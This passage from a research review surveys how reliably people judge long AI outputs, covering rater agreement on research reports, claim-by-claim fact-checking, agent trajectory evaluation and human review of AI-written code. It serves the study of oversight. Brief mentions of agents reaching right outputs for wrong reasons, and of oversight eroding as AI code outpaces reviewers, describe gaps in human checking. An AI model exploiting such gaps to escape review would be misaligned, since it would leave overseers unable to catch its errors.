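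where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k comparisons out of n.

| Comparisons | A wins overall if p = 0.60 | A wins overall if p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 25 | 85% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 84% |
| 401 | over 99.9% | 98% |

At p = 0.60, two raters judging the same pair would agree only 52% of the time, barely more than by chance. Yet a majority of 101 comparisons would almost always favor A. Part of the variation arises because the better system will write the worse report on some questions, not because raters make mistakes.

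Two automated judges can differ widely in how well they assess single reports even when both have system averages that correlate highly with human averages. Huang and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 73.5% of report pairs, and its average scores for whole systems had a correlation of 0.964 with the human averages. A simpler judge agreed on only 61.2% of pairs, but its system-level correlation was still 0.930.

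Hwang and colleagues found a smaller difference using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between the automated judge and the experts was 0.25 for single reports and 0.40 for systems. Because these figures compare people with an automated judge, they don't directly show whether two groups of people would rank the systems the same way.

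Averaging also doesn't remove biases that raters share. The experts ranked the research tool Elicit fifth of six systems, while the automated judge ranked it second. Without Elicit, the system-level tau rose to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues suspect that converting every report to the same format hurt Elicit's presentation. If they are right, more comparisons would only have made Elicit's low rank look more certain.

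### Reference answers and training

People can agree well about paragraph-length text when they have a reference answer to check against. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to compare answers with a reference that experts had reviewed. The annotators listed the key information in the reference, checked which answer contained more of it, and could declare a tie. Before starting, each had to reach 90% consistency on a practice set of 35 items. Two annotators then judged each comparison, which took about seven minutes, and their kappa was about 0.65.

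This is strong agreement for pairs that the team had chosen to be close in quality. But with the reference, annotators were judging which answer contained more of the expected information, which leaves less room for taste than judging which answer is better. The reference could also introduce systematic error, because two raters who follow it will both overlook any valid point it omits. Three new raters with doctorates later followed the same instructions and matched the English labels 73.3% of the time, so the procedure didn't make the comparisons easy.

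References and training don't always have this effect. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 annotators scored Korean answers from 1 to 5. They had a scoring guide, a reference answer that deserved a 5, and half an hour of training with examples. Two annotators gave the same answer identical scores only 52.2% of the time, and their scores were at least two points apart in 17.1% of cases. Exact agreement is harder to reach on a five-point scale than in a choice between two answers. If annotators had used all five scores equally often, 52.2% would correspond to a kappa of 0.40.

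The experts in the study by Lv and colleagues also trained on practice pairs and had to match at least 80% of the researchers' verdicts before they could start. They had no reference answers, and their kappa was 0.428. References may therefore help more than training does, but none of these teams compared the same raters with and without references or training.

### Does length itself reduce agreement?

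No study appears to have varied the length of AI answers, held everything else fixed and measured how often people agree. The closest evidence comes from machine translation. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) analyzed scores from two years of an annual translation competition. Agreement fell as documents got longer in the 2020 data, but leveled off for the longest documents in the 2019 data. However, the short and long documents were different texts, and the longer ones may have been harder in other ways.

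The same analysis found lower agreement when raters gave each document a single score than when researchers averaged scores for its segments. This may be partly because averaging reduces random error.

*The Next Chapter* (2023) reports the highest agreement on stories of five sentences and the lowest on those of more than 20, but the short and long stories came from different datasets, so length may not explain the difference. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about software code, the correlation between human and automated scores was 0.983 for answers under 100 words and 0.919 for those over 300. That drop is small, and it concerns agreement between people and models rather than among human raters.

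*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows why it is difficult to isolate the effect of length. In its original comparisons, the better output was almost always longer. To separate length from quality, the researchers produced longer versions of the weaker outputs and asked 12 of the original annotators to compare them with the best ones. But a longer version may also contain more useful analysis, so the researchers concluded that they could not separate the two. Their test also measured which output annotators preferred, not how often they agreed.

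Researchers could avoid this problem by planting a known number of errors in short and long versions of the same report. They could then give both versions to the same kind of raters, with the same rule for ties, and vary the reading time separately. This would measure accuracy as well as agreement.

Raters could agree less about longer texts even as their average accuracy rises, because longer texts can give them more evidence as well as more work, and only some raters may notice the extra evidence. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) found that raters significantly preferred human translations to machine translations when they saw whole documents, but not when they saw single sentences. In one example, the machine had translated the name of a festival in two different ways, which nobody could notice from one sentence.

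### Taste and fact

Raters who disagree about which report is more useful may both be right, because they need different things from a report, but if they disagree about whether a source supports a claim, at least one of them is wrong. An overall preference combines both kinds of disagreement, so the agreement rate alone can't show how much of each there is.

Much of the disagreement about long answers seems to come from different priorities. Xu and colleagues concluded from written justifications that their experts valued completeness, accuracy and clarity differently, and argued that this was not a failing. Hwang and colleagues found the same when they compared the medals annotators awarded with those annotators' ratings of separate qualities. One annotator's medals followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Even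 people with identical priorities would sometimes disagree, given that participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices only 68% of the time.

Agreement also varies with the subject. Lv and colleagues report kappas of 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. The difference between law and the arts is modest, at roughly 75% agreement versus 67% if chance agreement is 50%. Raters may agree more about law because they can settle more legal questions by checking facts, but the pairs of law reports may also have been further apart in quality.

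Raters can agree much more on narrow factual questions. In a study by Huang and colleagues, two raters scored 48 judgments about images in reports with a kappa of 0.887, compared with 0.466 for their overall preferences. The first figure gives partial credit for near misses, which somewhat exaggerates the gap. In *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025), five annotators reached kappas of 0.89 to 0.95 on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a one-sentence answer matched two shorter ones. The text they judged was very short, so these results are weak evidence about whether narrow questions work as well for a whole report.

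Raters can also disagree on factual questions. Doctors working with Hosseini and colleagues had to say which of two answers was more correct, and their kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.27 across the four batches. If both answers are broadly accurate, choosing between them still means weighing a minor error in one against an omission in the other.

Hwang and colleagues tried to separate these judgments by having annotators rate each quality on its own. The annotators flagged irrelevant passages, rated from 1 to 5 how fully the report covered what they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. They then ranked the reports overall. The whole process took about 90 minutes for three reports, nearly twice as long as ranking alone.

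The researchers ran this test at two levels of expertise. In the first test, four annotators chose existing questions in or near their own field, which gave 60 pairs. In the second, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew very well, often from their own research, which gave 75 pairs. The table shows how often an automated judge's scores matched the annotator's judgment of which answer won or whether they tied.

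| Automated score | Human judgment | Questions in or near their field | Questions they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Coverage | Overall preference | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| Coverage | Coverage | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | Overall preference | 31.7% | 22.7% |
| Relevance | Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |

The automated coverage score looked useless when the researchers compared it with overall preferences, but it matched the annotators' own coverage ratings more than half the time. A low match with overall preferences may therefore simply mean that the annotators cared about something other than coverage.

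The effect of expertise is less certain. Hwang and colleagues found that their automated judge's overall scores matched the annotators 57.3% of the time on questions the annotators had written, down from 65.0% on other questions. They conclude that the judge resembles a researcher from a neighboring field more than a specialist. But the drop is within the margin of error for samples this small, the questions differed between the tests, and the team had to replace one of the systems. The results also don't show whether specialists agree more with each other, because each annotator judged a separate set of questions.

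In a follow-up, annotators reconsidered 151 passages where they and the automated judge had disagreed about relevance, and they saw the judge's reasoning where it was available. They could keep their verdict, switch, or call the difference subjective. They kept their original verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. They switched more often on questions near their field, and were more likely to call the difference subjective on questions they had written. Some switches probably corrected real oversights, but in others the annotator may have deferred to a plausible explanation on a topic they knew less well.

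## Can people check the facts in a long text?

People can check a long text fairly reliably if they take it one small claim at a time and know where to find the evidence. When the evidence is scattered across a research literature, even specialists overlook many errors. Claim-by-claim checking also takes more work as texts get longer, and a text can pass it and still be misleading.

### Splitting a text into claims

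Most fact-checking studies of long AI answers follow the same four steps. Someone splits the text into small claims that each state one piece of information. A checker looks for evidence on each claim, then labels it supported or unsupported. The text's score, called factual precision, is the share of its claims that the evidence supports.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, developed the best-known version. They asked three AI systems of the time for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A model proposed a list of claims for each biography and annotators corrected it. A second group of annotators then compared every claim with Wikipedia. They could also mark a claim as irrelevant, which counted against the score. For a biography y,

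score(y) = (claims in y that Wikipedia supports) / (all claims in y).

Checking one biography cost about $4, or 10 to 15 cents per claim. Two annotators labeled the same tenth of the data to measure agreement.

| System | Claims per biography | Agreement between annotators | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26 | 96% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 35 | 90% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 41 | 88% | 71.5% |

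If both annotators used the three labels as often as the totals suggest, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. The experts who chose between whole research reports for Lv and colleagues had a kappa of only 0.43. The two annotators agreed less on the systems that wrote more claims and got more of them right, but three systems are too few to show why.

Min and colleagues reviewed 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported and found that three were mislabeled. Such errors typically occurred because the Wikipedia page of the person the claim was about didn't mention the fact.

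### Rating clauses instead of whole summaries

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of checking with overall ratings. Its 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers had an average length of a little over 200 words. Three people gave each summary a single score for faithfulness, or how well it matched its source. Three people also judged every clause as faithful or unfaithful, and the researchers averaged those verdicts.

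On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators was 14.0 points for overall ratings and 7.8 for clause-based scores. For the stories alone, the figures were 18.5 and 6.8.

Part of this improvement is arithmetic, because an average of many yes-or-no judgments varies less than a single score. Two people who notice the same errors may also give the text different scores, such as 60 and 80. The smaller spread therefore doesn't prove that annotators found more errors. Both methods ranked the AI systems in the same order.

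In a separate test that measured accuracy, the researchers altered a clause in each of 50 story summaries, for example by changing a name or negating a statement, and mixed in 50 unaltered summaries. Annotators judged the clauses correctly 93% of the time. The median time per clause was 41 seconds overall but 116 seconds for the first five clauses, probably because annotators were still getting to know a story of about 5,000 words. Highlighting the relevant passages didn't make annotators more accurate.

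Annotators can save time by checking only some of the clauses. Scores based on a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, but the spread between annotators grew by 30% to 40%. Krishna and colleagues warn that partial checking may miss problems in summaries with very few errors, though this mattered little for the summaries they studied, which had many errors.

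### Errors in longer answers

Longer answers contain more claims to check, and a larger share of them are wrong. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for texts of 100 to 500 words. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5% in the shortest biographies to 90.5% in the longest. In descriptions of other topics, such as a virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has five times as many claims as a 100-word one and between eight and nine times as many errors.

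These figures come from an automated checker, which matched the majority verdict of three human annotators on 89% of 786 claims. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77. The checker's 11% error rate is larger than the four-point drop it measured, so the trend is reliable only if its errors are about equally common in short and long texts.

Min and colleagues found in 2023 that claims were less accurate toward the end of a biography, and suspected that early errors were part of the cause. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o continue a biography from a false opening sentence, such as one with the wrong birth date. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as after a true opening (91.2% versus 90.8%). They concluded that accuracy falls mainly because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. In support of this, accuracy fell more when the model kept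 writing about one topic than when it covered several.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) suggests that running out of familiar facts isn't the only cause. It compared models' answers to separate short questions with their answers to one long question that asked for the same facts. Almost all the models were less accurate on the long question, and they did worse on the facts it asked for later.

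Errors are more common after the opening of a text. GPT-4o's first sentences were 97% accurate, compared with 91% for the rest of the text. But de Langis and colleagues found that readers tend to skip more toward the end of an answer. Someone who can't check every claim will therefore probably find more errors by checking a random sample than by checking the same number of claims from the beginning.

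### What the score leaves out

Factual precision doesn't measure omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that scores well but omits how she became queen. A model can raise its score by writing less and leaving out uncertain claims. The score also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers it as much as a wrong cause of death.

A text can also give a false account even when each of its claims is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes an AI-written biography of "Dick Hanley" that combined the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of a man from American football. Wikipedia supported each claim, so the biography scored 100%. When human annotators required all claims that seemed to be about one person to match the same person's page, the scores of two models fell by 8% to 16%. The study deliberately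 used names that several people share, so such mix-ups are probably rarer in ordinary use.

The order of events can also mislead readers. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, rearranged the events in 1,303 story summaries to imply false causes. In their main example, a woman's outing with another man seems to provoke her partner's violence, although the violence came first. An automated version of FActScore, which checks claims one by one, scored the true summary above the rearranged one about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The same model did so 64% of the time when it judged each summary as a whole. A person who checked the claims one by one would have the same problem, because each claim is true.

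Splitting can also introduce errors. Zhao and colleagues point out that a claim such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" can't be checked once it is separated from the sentence that names the film. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) notes that FActScore's method of extracting claims works only for biographies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting mixed, since splitting can add noise as well as improve accuracy.

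**Unsettled claims.** FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim and that the source never contradicts itself. These assumptions roughly hold for biographies and Wikipedia, but many claims in news or research are harder to settle, and studies treat them differently. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) told experts to mark a claim in an AI answer about the news as false only if clear evidence contradicted it, so ambiguous claims counted as true. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) counted inconclusive claims as unsupported when scoring automated checkers. An unsettled claim would therefore raise a text's score under the *NewsBench* rule and lower it under the *DeepFact* rule.

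Scores also vary with the checker. GPT-4's biographies scored 73%, 60% or 50% depending on which models checked them, according to figures compiled in *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025). The ranking of the ten models being scored barely changed, so such scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how much of a text is true.

### Specialists checking research reports

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well specialists check claims when the evidence could be anywhere in the published literature. They recruited PhD students with publications in fields such as public health and control theory. Each wrote six research questions in their own specialty, which AI systems answered with long reports. Each specialist then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set had 15 reports, which implies only five specialists.

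They judged about 40 claims per report. The researchers favored claims that were important to the report's argument or that an automated checker had doubted. They also hid test claims with known answers among the others. To make a false test claim, they altered a real sentence from a report, imitating errors they had seen AI systems make:

- One alteration swapped the findings of two papers.
- Another changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300.
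- A third turned one of several factors behind students' listening scores into "the primary factor".

The researchers chose narrow statements with a citation as the true test claims. A model and then a person confirmed that the cited source supported each statement.

The specialists were right on 60.8% of the test claims. They had reported high confidence in their answers, and they knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

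This figure is easy to misread because most of the test claims were false. The set had 120 altered claims and 23 supported ones, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The result therefore mostly measures how many false claims the specialists caught.

The specialists' false positive rate, the share of false claims they accepted, must have been between 27% and 47%. Their accuracy of 60.8% means they judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly. If they accepted all 23 supported claims, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53%. If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87, or 73%.

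The ratio also means that the 60.8% doesn't apply to ordinary reports, where more of the claims are true. Of the unaltered claims in the test set, 27% were unsupported. With that mix, specialists who recognized every true claim and caught 53% of the false ones would be right 87% of the time, but they would still accept almost half of the false claims.

Planted errors may be harder or easier to spot than natural ones, but there is some evidence that experts also struggle with natural claims. The team's AI checker disagreed with 90 of 200 labels from ExpertQA, an earlier dataset in which experts had judged AI answers. Specialists reviewed 30 of these disputes without seeing either verdict and agreed with the checker in 28. They could use AI tools, which may have biased them toward its verdicts.

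Krishna and colleagues also planted errors, and their annotators were right 93% of the time. Those annotators probably did better mainly because they had to search only one story. But many of the errors were also easier to spot, since they were simple changes of name or meaning.

Adding a second specialist may not help much. In a pilot study for DeepFact, annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first annotator. This can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

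### Ruling on disputes

The specialists did much better when they judged disagreements between an AI agent and the current labels. In three further rounds, an agent researched each claim and gave a verdict with evidence. When the verdict differed from the current label, the specialist decided which was better supported. The specialists didn't know how good the agents were, and the researchers had told them that both the verdict and the label could be wrong.

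| Round | AI agent | Accuracy on test claims | Claims that needed expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The published breakdown of decisions matches the first audit round and shows that the specialists weren't just copying the agent. The agent alone was right on 104 of the 143 test claims (73%), and after the audit the specialists were right on 115. They accepted the agent's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where only the agent had been right, and kept their answer in 19 of the 23 where only they had been right. Both had been wrong in another 16 cases, and none of those answers improved.

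The same specialists saw the same test claims in every round. The researchers didn't reveal which claims were tests until the end, so the specialists couldn't simply learn the answers. But the specialists got more time with each disputed claim, and no comparison group revisited the claims without an agent. Some of the rise to 90.9% could therefore come from looking a second or third time. The 16 uncorrected cases don't rule this out, because a specialist has little reason to reconsider a claim when both sides agree on it.

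Much of the gain probably comes from comparing two sets of evidence. When Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the specialists with AI agents, every auditing agent was also more accurate than the agent it audited.

The small number of true claims in the test is a problem here too. Specialists who get used to having their labels challenged might start rejecting true claims, and with only 23 of those in the test, their scores would hardly change. They still had 13 test claims wrong after the last round, and in the worst case all 13 were among the 23 true ones.

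### What it costs to check every claim

People can agree on thousands of small judgments if each question is narrow enough. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently reviewed 20 recorded runs of AI research agents. Each run contained about 155 actions and 286 claims, and the full set came to around 8,800 units. The annotators' agreement reached a kappa of 0.83.

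Their task was much narrower than the one in DeepFact. They checked whether the team's software had copied each run correctly, split it into sensible units, matched the agent's actions to the user's request, and traced errors back to their source within the run. They didn't check whether the claims were true, which helps explain how they could take only 10 to 20 seconds on each unit.

Even at this speed, one pass through the 20 runs took 25 to 50 person-hours, and the team repeated the procedure three times.

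The table shows the time per claim in four studies and how long a report with 200 claims would take to check at each rate. The times for Min and colleagues are estimates based on the $4 cost and hourly pay of $15 to $25.

| Study | Where the evidence was | Time per claim or unit | Time for 200 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | The recorded run | 10–20 seconds | 35–65 minutes | Kappa of 0.83 |
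| Min and colleagues | Wikipedia | about 15–35 seconds | 1–2 hours | 88–96% agreement |
| Krishna and colleagues | One story | 41 seconds | 2.3 hours | 93% accuracy |
| Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues | The research literature | about 25 minutes, all rounds | 85 hours | 60.8% accuracy alone, 90.9% after audits |

The last row divides the project's total of more than 400 expert-hours by the 944 claims in the benchmark. The result probably overstates the time for an average claim, because the researchers selected important and doubtful ones, but they report that a single difficult claim can take hours.

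Splitting a text into individual claims makes people's judgments more reliable, but checking time then grows in proportion to the number of claims. Comparing the claims with each other to catch contradictions and misleading combinations would take even longer.

Specialists in the DeepFact study earned about $30 an hour on average. At that rate, 85 hours of checking one report would cost about $2,500. By comparison, Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgment costs from about $1 to more than $10. A developer could afford to check a few dozen reports for evaluation, but it could hardly pay for training data on the scale of the 64,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected for short summaries.

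## Can people judge the work of agents that take many steps?

People agree well about whether an AI agent completed its task, but much less about which step made it fail. An agent takes one action after another, such as clicking a button, running a command or editing a file, and the full sequence, called a trajectory, can run to hundreds of steps. Checking a trajectory is like checking a long report claim by claim, except that later steps can repair earlier mistakes or build on them.

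Researchers ask raters whether the task succeeded, which steps were wrong, and, if it failed, which step caused the failure. The first answer is enough to rank agents, but developers also need the other two to fix an agent or train it on feedback about single steps.

### Whether the task succeeded

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, measured agreement on whether agents operating a desktop computer had succeeded at their tasks. The runs averaged about 60 steps, and most involved several applications, such as a bank's website and a word processor. Ten graduate students in AI judged the runs. Each had the task instruction, the full history of actions, the screenshots and a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no requirements (about 18 per run in one sample). A run succeeded only if it met every requirement.

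For three of the agents, a second student independently judged 30% of the runs. The last column of the table is estimated from the agreement and kappa figures.

| Agent | Agreement | Kappa | Runs that students passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 | about 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 | about 10% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 | about 37% |

Raw agreement was highest for the agents that nearly always failed, where verdicts are likely to match by chance, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was also high. When one student judged a run successful, the other did too about 85% to 89% of the time.

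The rubric probably explains much of this agreement, since it replaces one broad verdict with many narrow ones. Weak agents' runs are also easier to judge. A run that misses five requirements fails even if two students disagree about one of them, whereas the verdict on a nearly perfect run can depend on a single disputed requirement. The team measured agreement only for the three weaker agents. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the same tasks, so its runs would have been a harder test.

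Some tasks don't need a human to judge the outcome. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service agents, a program compares the final state of a database with the correct one. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that agents can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so users need to review how an agent worked as well as what it produced.

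### Which steps were wrong

A failed run usually contains several errors, and most of them don't matter in the end. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs from existing benchmarks. They found 381, or 7.6 per run. The team set aside the one error in each run that had caused the failure and followed what happened to the other 331:

- The agent later repaired 62% of them.
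- Another 31% persisted to the end of the run.
- The remaining 7% stayed uncorrected but had no effect. In one case an agent miscounted four search results as two and never used the number.

Errors can also look like ordinary progress. In one run that Hu and colleagues studied, an agent had to find the wage on a person's most recent tax return. It reached a page that listed the returns for 2024 and 2023, but opened the one for 2023. The click worked and the document was a real tax return, so nothing on the screen signaled a mistake. Across the study's 619 failed runs, about four-fifths of the root causes were errors of perception or planning, or cases where the agent stopped too early or ran out of steps. Such errors spread for a median of 17 steps before they surfaced.

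People agree well about whether a step is wrong once it has been pointed out to them. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked three professionals, each with more than ten years' experience in data science and language processing, to review errors that AI judges had flagged in customer service and data analysis runs. For each flag, they decided whether the AI judge was right about both the location and the reason, right only about the location, or wrong to raise it. They could see the whole run, including what happened after the flagged step.

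On 15 runs that all three annotators reviewed, their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa. The sample is small, and the annotators had discussed practice examples beforehand. They also didn't have to find any errors. Pisupati and colleagues left that step out because it would have taken much longer, so the result doesn't show whether three people would find the same errors without help. The specialists in the DeepFact study had a similar advantage when they ruled on an AI agent's objections instead of checking claims alone.

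### Which step caused the failure

The usual definition of a cause is counterfactual. Qi and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting that step, leaving everything before it unchanged and letting the rest of the run proceed correctly, would have turned failure into success. The critical step is the earliest such error:

t* = min{t : correcting step t would have made the run succeed}.

Raters can't rerun the task with one step changed, so they have to imagine how it would have gone.

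*LongRCA Bench* by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gives an example in which a team of AI agents had to plan a three-day trip for at most $1,200. At step 73 of 223, one agent began recording nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights, so the lodging the agents later chose appeared to cost $317 instead of $634. A verifying agent approved the budget and later rechecked the lodging without noticing the mistake. Near the end, another agent corrected a separate arithmetic error but did not fix the hotel price. Flights cost $596, so the trip's real cost was $1,230 before food.

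The final itinerary left out the lodging price, and the original search results didn't show whether prices were per night. To trace the failure, a rater had to connect the itinerary with notes from almost 150 steps earlier and know the benchmark's pricing rule.

Zhang and colleagues collected failed runs of this kind from five benchmarks, covering software repair, command-line tasks, travel planning, customer service and web browsing. The runs averaged 156 steps, and most involved several agents with different roles, such as planner or verifier. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science had to name the role responsible for the failure and the earliest decisive error that went unrepaired. The students had considerable help, since they knew that the run had failed, saw the benchmark's verdict, and could navigate the run using an AI model's summaries, which described the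 activity without suggesting a cause.

For 294 of the runs, more than one student gave a judgment, which made 310 pairs of judgments. The students named the same role in 66.1% of pairs and the same step in 40.3%.

| Distance between the two chosen steps | All pairs | Pairs that named the same role | Pairs that named different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
| 1–5 steps | 10.0% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
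| 6–20 steps | 11.6% | 8.3% | 18.1% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |

Students who disagreed rarely chose steps that were close together. When they named different roles, the steps they chose were a median of 42 apart, which suggests that they explained the failure differently.

Some of the agreement on roles would occur by chance, because students had only a handful of roles to choose from in each run. If they chose each role about as often as the final labels did, they would match those labels by chance roughly 30% of the time, so 66.1% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5. Two people would rarely pick the same step out of 150 by chance, so kappa for the exact step is close to 0.4. Both values are well below the kappas for judging success, although the studies used different tasks and raters.

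Time may be part of the reason. The average run contained about 182,000 characters, equivalent to some 30,000 words of ordinary prose. Reading that much takes around two hours, but the students typically spent 30 to 40 minutes, so they must have skimmed or relied on the summaries to decide where to look. Pisupati and colleagues also cite about two hours for annotating a single run on SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark.

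Practice may also help. In an earlier calibration round on 100 other runs, the students named the same step in only 24.7% of pairs. The team then refined how students searched the histories and recorded evidence, but kept the same definition of a cause. The later runs could also have been easier.

Qi and colleagues found much higher agreement on the same kind of question. Three annotators judged each run, and their kappa for the critical step was 0.91 on customer service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120. The drop fits the idea that longer runs are harder to judge, but code is also harder to follow than a customer service chat. The coding runs were not much shorter than those in *LongRCA Bench*, so length can't explain the gap between 0.67 and roughly 0.4. The runs with several agents may be harder because raters have to decide whether an error began with the agent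 that gave an instruction or the one that carried it out.

Some failures may have no single cause. Suppose a planner gives a vague instruction, another agent misreads it, and a verifier misses the mistake. Better work by any of the three might have saved the task. *LongRCA Bench* settles some of these cases by rule. An instruction that already contains the error counts as the cause, and a verifier's oversight never counts as the cause in place of the original mistake. According to Zhang and colleagues, another benchmark, MP-Bench, accepts several plausible steps as the cause of one failure.

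Still, evidence and clear rules seem to resolve most disagreements. Two experts reviewed the disputed labels, and after a final check of all 1,200 runs, the team excluded only 60 for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support. But the experts may have settled some ambiguous cases by choosing one reasonable answer over another. The final labels also come from human judgment, so the study measures agreement and can't show how often the students were right.

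### How people review AI-written code

In practice, people most often judge agents' work in software development. A developer or an agent submits changes as a pull request, and colleagues can comment on the changes and approve them before they become part of the product. Studies of this process show how much people review, but rarely whether they catch errors.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents, 61% received no review. That figure means little alone, because many human-written pull requests also go unreviewed. It is fairer to compare AI-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects.

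| Pull requests in the same projects | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Received any review, including automated review | 71% | 65% |
| Received a review in which a person took part | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed only by people, as a share of those reviewed | 8% | 25% |
| Human review comments per reviewed pull request | 0.6 | 1.1 |

In these projects, people took part in reviewing AI-written and human-written changes about equally often, but their comments differed. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were commands to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Without those commands, AI-written changes received about half as many human review comments per reviewed change as human-written ones. Even that count overstates how much reviewing people did, because Duma and colleagues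 include short remarks such as "thanks".

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations about specific lines of code in 300 projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. They may have been more careful with AI-written code, or it may have needed more explanation. The study covers only conversations that took place, so it can't show how much code was accepted without one.

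### A company that ordered output doubled

The best evidence on what happens when agents produce more code than people can review comes from one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within twelve months.

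The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
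| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These are shares of a much larger total. If they cover the same period as the 3.1-fold growth, people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests and commented on about 1.7 times as many. The median reviewer wrote about as many commented reviews per month as before, around three, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The extra reviews were mostly approvals that left no sign of what the reviewer had checked.

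If those approvals were letting many more defects through, developers should have undone or repaired more of the new code. He and colleagues found no clear sign of this. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

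This is evidence against the idea that quality collapsed along with human review. Automated review may have caught some of the problems people no longer looked for, or the comments that disappeared may have been about matters that rarely cause failures. The AI-written changes may also have been safer to begin with.

But the measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects, and code that works now but will be hard to change later. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without records of the bugs, the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old problems or repairing new AI-written code.

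Allowing for size, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion. Human review therefore seems to have declined because reviewers had too much to do, not because they trusted AI-written code more.

This was one company with generous AI budgets, so others might see less growth in output and less strain on reviewers.

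### Users who supervise agents as they work

Code review happens after the work is done, but users can also supervise an agent while it works by approving actions or interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people do this with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asks permission before each action by default, but users can choose full auto-approval instead.

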